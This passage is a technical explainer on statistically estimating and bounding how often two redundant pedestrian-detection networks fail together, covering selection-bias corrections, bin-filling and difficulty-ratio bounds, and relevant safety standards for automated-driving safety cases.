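Even without an automatic search, an analyst has to decide what counts as fog or as a distant pedestrian. Guo and He simulated a trial of a drug that had no effect on anyone, in which the analyst could put a single boundary anywhere within a range and chose the place where the drug looked best. A lower bound that should have held in 95% of runs held in only 87%. The number of choices grows quickly. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (León and Anderson, 2026) starts with two measurements and four cut points on each, which allow up to 136 subgroups.

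This bias can raise or lower the estimate, depending on what the analyst wants to find. Someone looking for weaknesses will tend to choose boundaries that make the joint failure rate look higher, while a developer who needs to meet a limit can choose ones that make it look lower. In the earlier example with four strata, the networks failed together on 30% of encounters in dense fog and 1% in heavy rain. Merging the two into "bad weather" gives a rate of 2.5%, because heavy rain is much more common than dense fog.

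Writing down the boundaries before the test prevents both. In *Valid Data‐Driven Subgroup Selection With Uniform Guarantees in Clinical Trials*, Müller, Bornkamp and colleagues (2026) quote two other statisticians who compare choosing a subgroup afterwards to betting on "first past the post" instead of on a named horse.

### Measuring on separate data

The most dependable correction is to find slices on some data and measure them on other data:

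1. Before the search, divide the recordings into a discovery set and an estimation set, and keep all images from one drive in the same set.
2. Search the discovery set, then write each promising slice as a rule that people can apply without knowing how the networks did, such as "the pedestrian is holding an open umbrella".
3. Apply the rule to the estimation set or to new recordings, and draw a random sample from everything that fits.
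4. Run both networks on the sample and count the joint failures.

The written rule matters as much as the split, because if membership still depends on whether the networks failed, the slice will leave out successes in the new data too. The sample should also be random. Johnson and colleagues saved labelling by using the images that fit a description best, but those images may be unusually clear examples.

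Splitting the data leaves fewer images for estimating each slice's joint failure rate. If the assessor halves the 10,000 images in the 200-slice example, each slice has 25 images for discovery and 25 for estimation. The estimate from the second half is right on average, but there is a 60% chance that this half contains no joint failure in the chosen slice. The 95% upper limit on the rate would then be 11%, which is too high to clear the slice.

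It is better to use all 10,000 images for discovery and collect new ones only for the slices that look bad. Suppose the assessor follows up every slice with four or more joint failures. If all the slices have a true rate of 2%, about 3.6 slices will qualify on average. With 600 new images each, these slices would typically show 12 joint failures, which gives an upper limit of about 3.8% even after a correction for testing five slices. A slice with a true rate of 10% would have a 75% chance of being followed up, and about 60 joint failures in its new images would then make the problem obvious.

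The winner's curse returns if the assessor measures several slices on new data and reports only the worst. With ten slices of 50 new images and a true rate of 2% in each, there is a 56% chance that at least one shows 6% or more. *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference* (Kuriabov, Tong and Li, 2026) addresses this by applying Guo and He's correction to estimates from held-out patients. In an HIV trial where standard tests found no difference between patients in how well the treatment worked, its method reported no subgroups, while competing methods reported several.

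Slice searches can also be unstable, returning different slices when the discovery set changes slightly. In *Distilling heterogeneous treatment effects*, Huang, Tang and Kenney (2026) propose an index of how similar two sets of subgroups are, and use it to choose the model that finds the most stable subgroups. An assessor could run a slice search on several random subsets of the discovery set and first follow up the slices that appear repeatedly.

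Some methods recover part of the lost data. Cross-fitting finds a slice in each half, measures it in the other half, and averages the results. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, found that this worked best when the candidates were truly similar. However, the slices found in the two halves may differ, and the average then describes neither. Guo, Zhou and He, in *Inference with Combined Data from Subgroup Selection and Validation Phases*, remove the selection bias from the first trial's data before combining it with data from the follow-up.

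### Bounds that cover every candidate

If new data aren't available, the assessor can calculate limits that hold for all the candidate slices at once, including whichever one turns out worst. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the allowed error probability by the number of candidates. For 200 slices and an overall error probability of 5%, each limit is allowed a 0.025% chance of being wrong.

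For a slice with 4 joint failures in 50, the ordinary 95% lower limit is 2.8%, so the slice seems worse than the 2% average. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit to 0.6%, so 4 failures are no longer enough to conclude that the slice is worse than average. The corrected limit would exceed 2% only if the slice had at least 7 failures in 50. The correction therefore makes real weaknesses harder to detect. A slice with a true rate of 10% would have only a 23% chance of reaching 7 failures, but a 75% chance of reaching the follow-up on new data.

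A claim that no slice is too dangerous requires upper limits, which loosen more. For the slice with 4 failures, the upper limit rises from 17% to 29%. Even for a slice with no failures, it rises from 6% to 15%.

The correction has to count every slice the search could have returned, not just those reported. With the 142,500 three-attribute combinations from the earlier example, a slice of 50 images would need 10 failures instead of 7, a modest increase for 700 times as many candidates. The bounds also hold when slices overlap, but they are then stricter than necessary because slices that share images tend to have similar results.

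### Correcting the estimate by resampling

Guo and He's method takes account of the overlap and produces a corrected estimate as well as a limit. It is a form of bootstrap, the resampling method suggested earlier for repeated drives. An ordinary bootstrap treats the measured gaps between slices as real, so it underestimates how easily another slice could have come out worst. Guo and He therefore raise each slice almost to the level of the worst one. If p_i is the measured rate of slice i, p_max is the highest measured rate and n is the total number of images, they add

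d_i = (1 − n^(r − 0.5)) (p_max − p_i)

where r is a setting between 0 and 0.5. With 10,000 images and r = 1/30, this closes 98.6% of each gap.

In each resample, the assessor recalculates every slice's rate, adds d_i to it, takes the highest result and subtracts p_max. The average of these differences estimates the bias, and subtracting that average from p_max gives the corrected rate. Subtracting the 95th percentile of the differences instead gives a lower limit.

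In a simulation with ten subgroups and a drug that had no effect, ordinary 95% lower limits held in only 59% of runs. With a small value of r, the corrected limits held in 94% to 95%. Guo and He also reanalysed simulated data resembling those from MONET1. They used the hazard ratio, where a value below 1 favours the drug:

| Subgroups considered | Corrected hazard ratio | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
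| No correction | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 16 | 0.82 | 1.02 |

If the researchers had considered eight or more subgroups, the result would not have been significant. Guo and He could not find a record of how many subgroups the trial's researchers considered. An assessor should therefore ask for a log of every slice search, including unsuccessful ones.

The method can correct too much. *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes* (2026) repeated some of the simulations and found that the limits held in 95% to 97% of runs. But as the true difference between subgroups grew, the corrected estimate went from slightly too high to too low. For a slice that really is dangerous, an estimate that is too low is less safe than one that is too high.

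Rare failures make this worse, because the method assumes a fixed number of subgroups whose estimates are close to normally distributed. In the 200-slice example, about 73 slices have no joint failures, so resampling them shows no variation. By a rough calculation, the corrected rate for the worst slice is near 1%, half its true value. The method suits data with a few dozen slices and many failures in each, which most joint-failure datasets don't have.

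León and Anderson add two conditions that apply directly here. The search should rank candidate slices by the quantity being reported, the joint failure rate, rather than by a clustering method's internal score. The list of candidates should also stay fixed during resampling. If every resample produces new clusters, the bootstrap measures how the search behaves in general instead of correcting the rate for one slice.

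*Subgroup Identification Using the personalized Package* (2018) describes an older correction that repeats the whole search on each resample of the data. The assessor measures each slice found this way in both the resample and the original data, then subtracts the average gap from the original estimate. This is the easiest method to add to an existing tool, but it multiplies the computing time by the number of resamples. The gap is also only approximate, because the resample and the original data share most of their images.

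### Shrinking towards the average

Shrinkage moves each slice's rate towards the average of all slices, as partial pooling did for strata. Berman and colleagues use a version that sets the weight on a slice's own result to

(true variance between slices) / (true variance between slices + sampling variance of the slice)

and estimates both variances from the data. In the 200-slice example, chance explains nearly all of the variation, so the weight is close to zero and every slice gets an estimate near 2%, which is correct.

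Shrinkage can hide a slice that is truly different. Suppose 199 slices have a rate of 2% and one has a rate of 20%. The variance between slices is still small, so that slice's measurement gets a weight of only about 0.28, and its estimate drops from 20% to 7%. *Commentary on: Subgroup analysis and interpretation for phase 3 confirmatory trials* (2019) makes a similar objection for drug regulators. A method that assumes subgroups respond alike is a poor choice for finding those that respond differently.

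Alam, Kundu and Linero (2025) report more favourable results in *Decision Theoretic Subgroup Detection With Bayesian Machine Learning*. They used the same patients to find and measure subgroups, and their intervals were still about as reliable as intended when the model included suitable shrinkage. Without it, the intervals were very unreliable. This approach makes better use of the data than splitting does, but it depends on assumptions about how much slices differ, which are hard to check with only a handful of joint failures. It is a reasonable way to decide which slices to follow up first.

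### Finding conditions that are safe

Within clinical statistics, the work of Müller and colleagues comes closest to what a safety argument needs. They look for patients who are safe enough to go without monitoring after a dose, rather than for the worst subgroup. They aim to show, at a confidence level such as 95%, that every type of patient in the chosen group has a low risk, not just the group on average.

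For two pedestrian detectors, the assessor could order the tests by visibility. The assessor starts with the clearest conditions and tests whether the joint failure rate there is below a limit. If the test passes, the assessor repeats it at slightly worse visibility, and stops at the first test that doesn't pass. For a limit of 1% and 95% confidence, a test passes after 449 encounters without a joint failure, counting from the visibility being tested towards worse conditions. This is 150 more than a test with a fixed number of encounters would need, because the assessor can check the results as they accumulate.

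The method finds a visibility above which the pair meets the limit. This result still holds in a foggier region because it applies to each level of visibility separately. But the method assumes that joint failures never become more common as visibility improves. Müller and colleagues cite a proof that, without some assumption of this kind, a method that controls errors will usually select almost nothing when the measurements are continuous. The guarantee also covers only the conditions included in the analysis, so both networks could still fail together much more often on people with umbrellas on a clear day.

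Network tests are in some ways easier than clinical trials. A patient usually receives only one of the treatments, but both networks can process every image, so the assessor does not need to estimate what the other network would have done. Collecting a new sample of street scenes is also usually much easier than running a second trial. The main disadvantage is that joint failures are rare, which is a good reason to put most of the effort into collecting new data for a few written slices.

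### Is an overestimate harmless?

An assessor might argue for skipping these corrections because they all take data or effort, and an uncorrected estimate usually overstates the danger of the worst slice, which seems to be the more cautious error. This argument is partly right. Berman and colleagues show that the highest measured value is, on average, at least as high as the highest true value among the candidates, so it can serve as a rough ceiling for the slices in the search.

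The slice with the highest measured joint failure rate is often not the one with the highest true rate. Suppose 199 slices of 50 images each have a true rate of 2%, and one more slice of the same size has a rate of 6%. The 6% slice alone has the highest measured rate in only 13% of tests, and it ties for highest in another 14%. In the other 73%, developers who start with the top slice will work on one with a true rate of 2%. Berman and colleagues define the resulting loss, called regret, as the true rate of the worst slice minus the true rate of the one chosen, which here is 4 percentage points.

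Trying to repair a slice that only looked bad by chance can also do harm. Johnson and colleagues warn that trying to improve a network on a group where it already does well may make it worse on others. When the developers retest the slice, its measured failure rate will probably fall even if the repair did nothing, and they may conclude that it worked.

Overestimating the rate for one slice also doesn't protect against a weakness that no slice isolates. Suppose 1% of the pedestrians in every slice carry umbrellas, and the two networks fail together on half of them but on only 1.5% of everyone else. Every slice then has a true rate of about 2%, and the highest estimate will again be about 9%. On a rainy street where 20% of pedestrians carry umbrellas, the true rate would be about 11%.

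## From slice estimates to a figure a safety case can use

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a pair of pedestrian detectors, it needs a joint failure rate and the conditions under which that rate holds. In the example with four strata, the testers measured 750 joint misses per million encounters, with a 95% interval from about 500 to 1,190. The testers ran both networks on the same images, so they didn't have to assume anything about how the networks' failures overlap.

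Many assessors have less data. A supplier may report only its network's overall failure rate, or two teams may have tested their networks on different images. The assessor can then calculate an upper bound instead of an estimate, but every such bound rests on assumptions, some of which are false for neural networks.

### What strata and slices leave unknown

A stratum's measured rate includes failures in slices that no search has found, but it holds only while the mix of inputs inside the stratum stays the same. Suppose the joint failure rate for pedestrians in heavy rain is 1%, a fifth of those pedestrians carry umbrellas, and all 30 joint misses involve pedestrians with umbrellas. The joint failure rate for pedestrians with umbrellas is then 5%. In a city where half the pedestrians carry umbrellas in heavy rain, the stratum's rate would be 2.5%, even if it rained no more often.

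Random sampling also bounds how many joint misses could come from conditions too rare to appear in the test. If 10,000 random daytime encounters include none of a certain kind, we can be 95% confident that this kind makes up less than 0.03% of daytime encounters. Even if both networks missed every pedestrian in encounters of this kind, that would add at most 270 joint misses per million encounters. The upper end of the interval already allows for roughly that many extra misses.

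That reasoning doesn't cover conditions that the sampling could never have picked. If every recording comes from a region without snow, more recordings from the same region say nothing about snow. Let u be the share of intended use that falls outside the tested conditions. In the worst case, both networks miss everyone there, so

J ≤ (1 − u) × J_tested + u

If 0.02% of encounters happen in snow, the figure rises from 750 to 950 per million. The American nuclear industry proposed similar reasoning for software in guidance from 2021. Analysts assume that a shared software fault disables entire safety systems, then calculate how much this raises the risk of damage to the reactor core. Bao and colleagues, who describe the guidance, object that such a cautious assumption can hide real improvements in safety.

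A carmaker can reduce u by making the car recognise conditions it was not tested in. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a car that detects heavy rain and slows down, asks the driver to take over or stops safely. Only the encounters in which the car fails to recognise such conditions would then count towards u. This recognition needs its own test, because snow that blinds the pedestrian detectors might also blind the snow detector.

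### When only one channel has results by stratum

Suppose the carmaker has tested A in every stratum, but B's supplier reports only that B misses 1.318% of pedestrians overall. B's misses could fall in any of the strata, and the joint failure rate is highest if they fall where A's miss rate is highest.

*The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004) turned this idea into a procedure called bin-filling. The paper studied a reactor with two shutdown systems. One was hardware only, and engineers could calculate its failure rate for each type of emergency. The other contained software, and they had only a single overall failure rate for it.

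For the two detectors, the assessor ranks the strata by A's failure rate and assumes B misses everyone in the worst stratum. The assessor then assigns the rest of B's overall failure rate to the next-worst stratum, and so on until none is left.

| Stratum | Exposure weight | A misses | Miss rate assigned to B | Joint misses per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense fog | 0.001 | 50% | 100% | 500 |
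| Heavy rain | 0.019 | 8% | 64% | 974 |
| Night | 0.080 | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Day | 0.900 | 1% | 0% | 0 |
| All | 1 | 1.342% | 1.318% | 1,474 |

The bound is 0.00147, about twice the measured 0.00075 and eight times the independence baseline of 0.000177. It is still only one ninth of the failure rate of B alone. The bound uses zeros for B at night and by day because A fails less often in those strata, so moving any of B's misses there would lower the total. B may still fail on some inputs in both.

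*A conservative bound for the probability of failure* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2014) gives the full proof and an example with six types of emergency and software that fails once in 1,000 demands. The bound in that example is 7.3 failures per million demands, compared with 0.68 if the software were equally likely to fail in every type. The bound is still 64 times lower than the failure rate of the better shutdown system alone. The detectors gain much less because A is weak in fog and rain, whereas the hardware system in the example fails in at most 0.9% of emergencies of any one type.

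Bin-filling assumes that at least one channel has the same failure rate on every input in a stratum. That is plausible for hardware if a stratum consists of emergencies that need the same pumps and sensors. Bishop and colleagues warned in 2004 that the bin-filling bound is too optimistic if the rate varies within a stratum.

For a trained network it always varies, but the calculation can still hold if the two networks' misses overlap within each stratum no more than they would by chance. In fog and heavy rain, the misses of A and B overlap more than that. Their measured rate is below 0.00147, but another pair's could be higher.

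The bound depends on how the inputs are divided into strata. If all of A's misses in rain are among the fifth of pedestrians who carry umbrellas, A misses 40% of that group and none of the other pedestrians in rain. Treating pedestrians with umbrellas as a separate stratum then raises the bound for the same two networks from 1,470 to 2,270 per million.

One remedy in the 2014 paper gives each stratum the highest failure rate of any input in it. For a fixed network, that rate is 100% in any stratum where the network has missed a person, so the remedy removes all the benefit. Bishop and colleagues say it is far better to estimate the software's failure rate for each type of emergency. For the same reason, a carmaker should use bin-filling to decide whether a supplier's overall figure could be enough, and then ask the supplier for results by stratum.

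### A bound from the range of difficulty

Bishop and Strigini derived a bound that uses p, the average failure rate of a single channel, and k, the difficulty of the hardest input divided by that of the easiest. The bound requires neither strata nor exposure weights.

For a given p and k, dependence is strongest when every input is either as hard or as easy as possible. Let z be the share of hard inputs. The expected joint failure rate, divided by the independence baseline, is

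[(k² − 1)z + 1] / [(k − 1)z + 1]²

This ratio peaks at z = 1/(k + 1), where hard and easy inputs each account for half of a channel's failures. Substituting that value gives

joint failure rate ≤ (k + 1)² / (4k) × p²

Network A misses 50% of pedestrians in fog and 1% by day, so an assessor might take k to be 50. The multiplier is then 13, and with p at 1.342% the bound is about 0.0023. The bound is reached when 2% of encounters have a difficulty of 34% and the rest 0.7%. The formula applies only while p is at most 2/(k + 1), which is 3.9% here, because a larger p would require the hard inputs to have a difficulty above 100%.

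A k of 50 is almost certainly too low. The fog rate averages over thin and thick fog and over near and distant people, and the daytime rate averages over empty and crowded pavements, so both are less extreme than the rates for the hardest and easiest inputs. If 90% of networks would fail on the hardest pedestrian in fog and one in 10,000 would fail on the easiest by day, k is 9,000. Since p is now above the limit, the assessor has to use a different version of the formula, which gives a bound of 0.0133. A single channel fails at a rate of 0.0134, so the assessor can claim almost no benefit from redundancy using this bound.

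The bound also falls only slightly when a network improves on easy inputs. If the developers halved A's daytime miss rate, p² would fall by more than half, but k would double to 100, so the bound would drop only from 0.0023 to 0.0020. Bishop and Strigini point out the odd consequence that a low bound requires evidence that even the easiest inputs are difficult enough.

Researchers tried to estimate k for a real industrial shutdown system by counting how many inputs and outputs each type of demand involves. The count ranged from 22 to 126, so k was 126/22, or 5.7, and the multiplier was about 2. This method doesn't work for pedestrian detectors, because a typical network runs the same calculations on every image.

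Like the theory behind it, the bound describes an average over possible pairs of networks. It can help a developer judge, before training anything, whether a second network from the same process might meet a target, but it can't show that the two networks installed in the car meet it.

### A bound that assumes no independence

Two networks can't fail together more often than the better of them fails. Applying this in every stratum gives

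J ≤ Σ w_s × min(p_As, p_Bs)

The bound holds however much the two networks' misses overlap, and the networks don't have to process the same images. But in the example with four strata, B is at least as good as A in every stratum, so the sum is B's overall failure rate, 0.0132, and the bound shows no gain over using B alone.

It becomes useful when the channels are weak in different strata. Suppose another car pairs a camera that performs poorly at night with a LiDAR that performs poorly in heavy rain. The figures are illustrative.

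| Stratum | Exposure weight | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Smaller rate | Contribution to the bound, per million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 0.70 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 700 |
| Clear night | 0.25 | 5% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 250 |
| Heavy rain | 0.05 | 1% | 25% | 1% | 500 |
| All | 1 | 1.37% | 1.35% | | 1,450 |

The camera and the LiDAR channels each miss slightly more pedestrians overall than A and B do, but their bound is 0.00145, nine times lower than the bound for A and B. The carmaker could claim this bound without testing the two channels together.

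The claim depends on how the test data record conditions. If the testers had logged only "clear day" and "everything else", the camera would miss 4.3% of pedestrians in the second group and the LiDAR 4.25%. The bound would rise to 0.0135, which is the LiDAR's overall failure rate. In *Estimating bounds on the reliability of diverse systems*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2003) emphasise that their bounds depend heavily on how the channels' failure rates vary between conditions and on how finely the data document that variation. In some cases, they write, a developer can show before a system enters service that its failure rate is below a bound very close to the true value.

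The assessor should use upper confidence limits instead of measured rates. Choosing whichever channel did better in each stratum also favours lucky results, for the same reason that the worst of many slices looks worse than it is. A developer can avoid this by stating before the test which channel the argument will rely on in each stratum.

### When the conditions of use change

Suppose the carmaker wants to sell the car with networks A and B in a region where dense fog accounts for 1% of encounters instead of 0.1%. If the failure rates within each stratum stay the same and the other three strata shrink in proportion, the assessor only has to recalculate the weighted sums.

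| Per million encounters, except the last row | Fog 0.1% | Fog 1% |
|---|---|---|
| A misses | 13,400 | 17,800 |
| Independence baseline | 177 | 305 |
| Joint misses, from the measured rates | 750 | 3,450 |
| Bin-filling bound | 1,470 | 5,570 |
| Difficulty-ratio bound with k = 50 | 2,340 | 4,120 |
| Smaller failure rate in each stratum | 13,200 | 17,100 |
| Beta factor for A | 5.6% | 19.4% |

Network A's failure rate rises by about a third, but the joint failure rate becomes 4.6 times as high. A regulator who monitored only the individual networks would see a modest decline in reliability.

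The new estimate is fairly precise, with a standard error of about 200 per million, because the testers reserved 1,000 images for fog. If they had allocated the images in proportion to the original exposure, only 19 would have come from fog, and the standard error would have been over 1,000 per million.

Recalculating the figure for a new region assumes that fog there is like the fog in the test. But sea fog may be thicker, or pedestrians there may walk on unlit roads. Testing both networks on about 200 local fog encounters would measure their joint failure rate to within 6 percentage points, enough to reveal a large difference from the original 30%.

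The last row of the table shows why an assessor shouldn't apply a beta factor measured under one set of conditions to another. The beta factor depends on the weather during testing as well as on the two networks. An assessor who multiplied the 5.6% measured in the original region by A's new failure rate would predict about 1,000 joint misses per million, less than a third of the recalculated figure.

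*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* mentions the beta factor but notes that it is hard to estimate from rare failures. When engineers can identify a common cause, the framework has them split the data by that cause and estimate separate failure probabilities for each stratum. Doing this for A and B and assuming independence within each stratum gives 493 joint misses per million. That is still about a third below the measured 750, so the split data should include joint failures as well as each network's own.

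### Pessimistic channels multiplied together

Developers sometimes accept that failures may be dependent but argue that their figures are cautious enough to compensate. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) reports this argument from engineers licensing a protection system that had to fail less than once in a million demands. The engineers claimed failure rates of one in 10,000 for one channel and one in 100 for the other. They believed both claims were so pessimistic that the product, one in a million, would be a safe estimate even with some dependence.

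Littlewood and Povyakalo ask the assessor to state a doubt d, the probability that the channels are worse than independent. If they are, the worst case is that they fail together as often as the better channel fails. The probability of a joint failure on the next demand is therefore at most

(1 − d) × p_A p_B + d × min(p_A, p_B)

With a doubt of 10%, the engineers' figure becomes 11 in a million instead of one. Even a doubt of 1% doubles it.

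Failure-free testing of the whole system can reduce the doubt. In one of their examples, each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the initial doubt is 10%, which gives a bound of about 100 system failures per million demands. After 2,000 demands without a system failure, the bound falls to 21 per million and the doubt to below 4%. This would not help with networks A and B, because the test has already shown that they fail together more often than independent networks would. With a doubt close to 100%, the formula gives the failure rate of the better network.

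### What the standards require

Four standards are relevant to this kind of argument, but none provides a ready-made method for estimating how often two networks miss the same pedestrian.

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, and its Part 9 includes the analysis of dependent failures. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* defines a common cause failure as the failure of two or more elements from "a single specific event or root cause". However, ISO states that Part 9 doesn't address nominal performance, which is how well a system works when nothing is broken. Two networks that both miss a pedestrian in fog may be running as designed, so a complete Part 9 analysis might omit this joint failure.

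Part 9 also lets developers meet a demanding requirement with two components built to a lower integrity level if the components are sufficiently independent and each meets the requirement by itself. Under BMW's framework, perception channels don't qualify because each has a known chance of missing objects, so every channel must keep the original level.

A revision of ISO 26262 is under way, but the draft listed in ISS's *ISO/WD 26262-9.2* still excludes nominal performance from its scope. Omnex's *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) lists the new edition as expected in the second quarter of 2028.

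In principle, ISO 21448 covers joint failure through its requirements on triggering conditions and on dependence between channels. Engineers at BMW complain that it is vague about how to turn an acceptable accident rate for the vehicle into a performance target for each component. ISO/PAS 8800, which adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning, starts from targets that have already been set. An assessor should therefore check that the safety case contains a target for joint failure and one for each network.

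IEC 61508, the general standard for industrial safety systems, includes a way to calculate a beta factor, but it applies to hardware, according to Interoperable Europe's *IEC 61508-6:2010*. Govardhan Rao et al. explain that the analyst answers 37 checklist questions on eight topics. The score reflects the precautions the designers took rather than a count of joint failures. For A and B, the measured beta factor is 2% by day and 60% in fog, so no single score could be right for both conditions.

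The third edition of IEC 61508 will give common cause failures more prominence. A draft of Part 2, summarised in iTeh Standards' *prEN IEC 61508-2:2025* (2025), includes a mandatory annex on analysing them. Genorma's *IEC 61508-2 ED3* shows that voting on the new Part 2 closed on 13 November 2026, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date for the edition.

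Some industries have instead set a fixed minimum for the probability that a second channel fails once the first has failed. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2002), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Software-based Systems*, call such limits rules of thumb that may lack a solid scientific basis. They see this as a particular problem for software, because there is little experience on which to base the limits. Neural networks in cars have an even shorter record.

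### What an assessor should ask to see

The most useful document is the raw test log, with one row per encounter. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini argue for recording what each channel did on every test, which gives four possible outcomes instead of just "system worked" or "system failed". If each row also names the stratum and the drive, the assessor can recalculate every figure in the safety case. The assessor should also ask for:

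- the rule that assigns encounters to strata, with proof that it predates the results
- the source of the exposure weights, including how many separate foggy or rainy days they rest on
- the joint failure count, the number of tests and an upper limit for every stratum, so that a low overall rate can't hide a high one in fog
- a record of every slice search, and results on fresh data for the slices that looked worst
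- the share of intended use that the test didn't cover, and what the car does in those conditions
- the joint failure rate under the least favourable mix of conditions in which the car may operate

Reviewers can check a claimed joint failure rate against two figures. A developer who claims a rate below the one that independence within each stratum would give (493 per million for A and B) needs strong evidence from joint tests. The joint rate also can't exceed the upper bound found by taking the smaller of the two networks' failure rates in each stratum and computing the weighted sum. If the reported rate is above that bound, there is an error in the counts or the weights.

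The assessor should also ask which assumption each figure depends on. A bin-filling bound fails if the networks share a weakness inside a stratum, even though it may look as precise as a measured rate. When joint test results exist, a developer who reports only a bound from separate tests should explain why.

### When to estimate again

Changing either network requires a new joint test, even if the change improves that network. Suppose B's supplier retrains it and cuts its daytime miss rate from 1% to 0.6%. In fog, B still misses 45% of pedestrians, but A also misses a larger share of the pedestrians B now misses, so the joint failure rate rises from 30% to 40%. B's overall failure rate falls by 27%, while the overall joint failure rate rises from 750 to 850 per million, assuming that daytime joint misses stay the same. Testing B alone would show only the improvement. Changing the cameras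 or their position on the car can have the same effect.

If exposure changes but the strata still describe the conditions, the estimate only needs to be recalculated. The carmaker can specify in advance, in the safety case, when to do this. If the limit were 1,500 joint misses per million, the upper end of the 95% interval for A and B would reach it once fog made up about 0.2% of encounters, twice the original share. The carmaker can monitor that share from vehicle logs without labelling any pedestrians.

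Joint misses on the road are harder to monitor because neither network outputs a detection. Searching recordings for pedestrians whom the networks detected late, then checking the earlier frames, can reveal some of them. Cases in which only one network detects a pedestrian are easier to count, but their number may fall either because both networks have improved or because they have started missing the same people.

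In BMW's framework, field monitoring is part of the safety argument, since the mix of hazardous situations may change over time, possibly because of the automated cars themselves. In its example, a team works around the clock to review every emergency stop the fleet makes. If unexpected incidents cluster in one area, the company sets criteria for shutting the system down there immediately.
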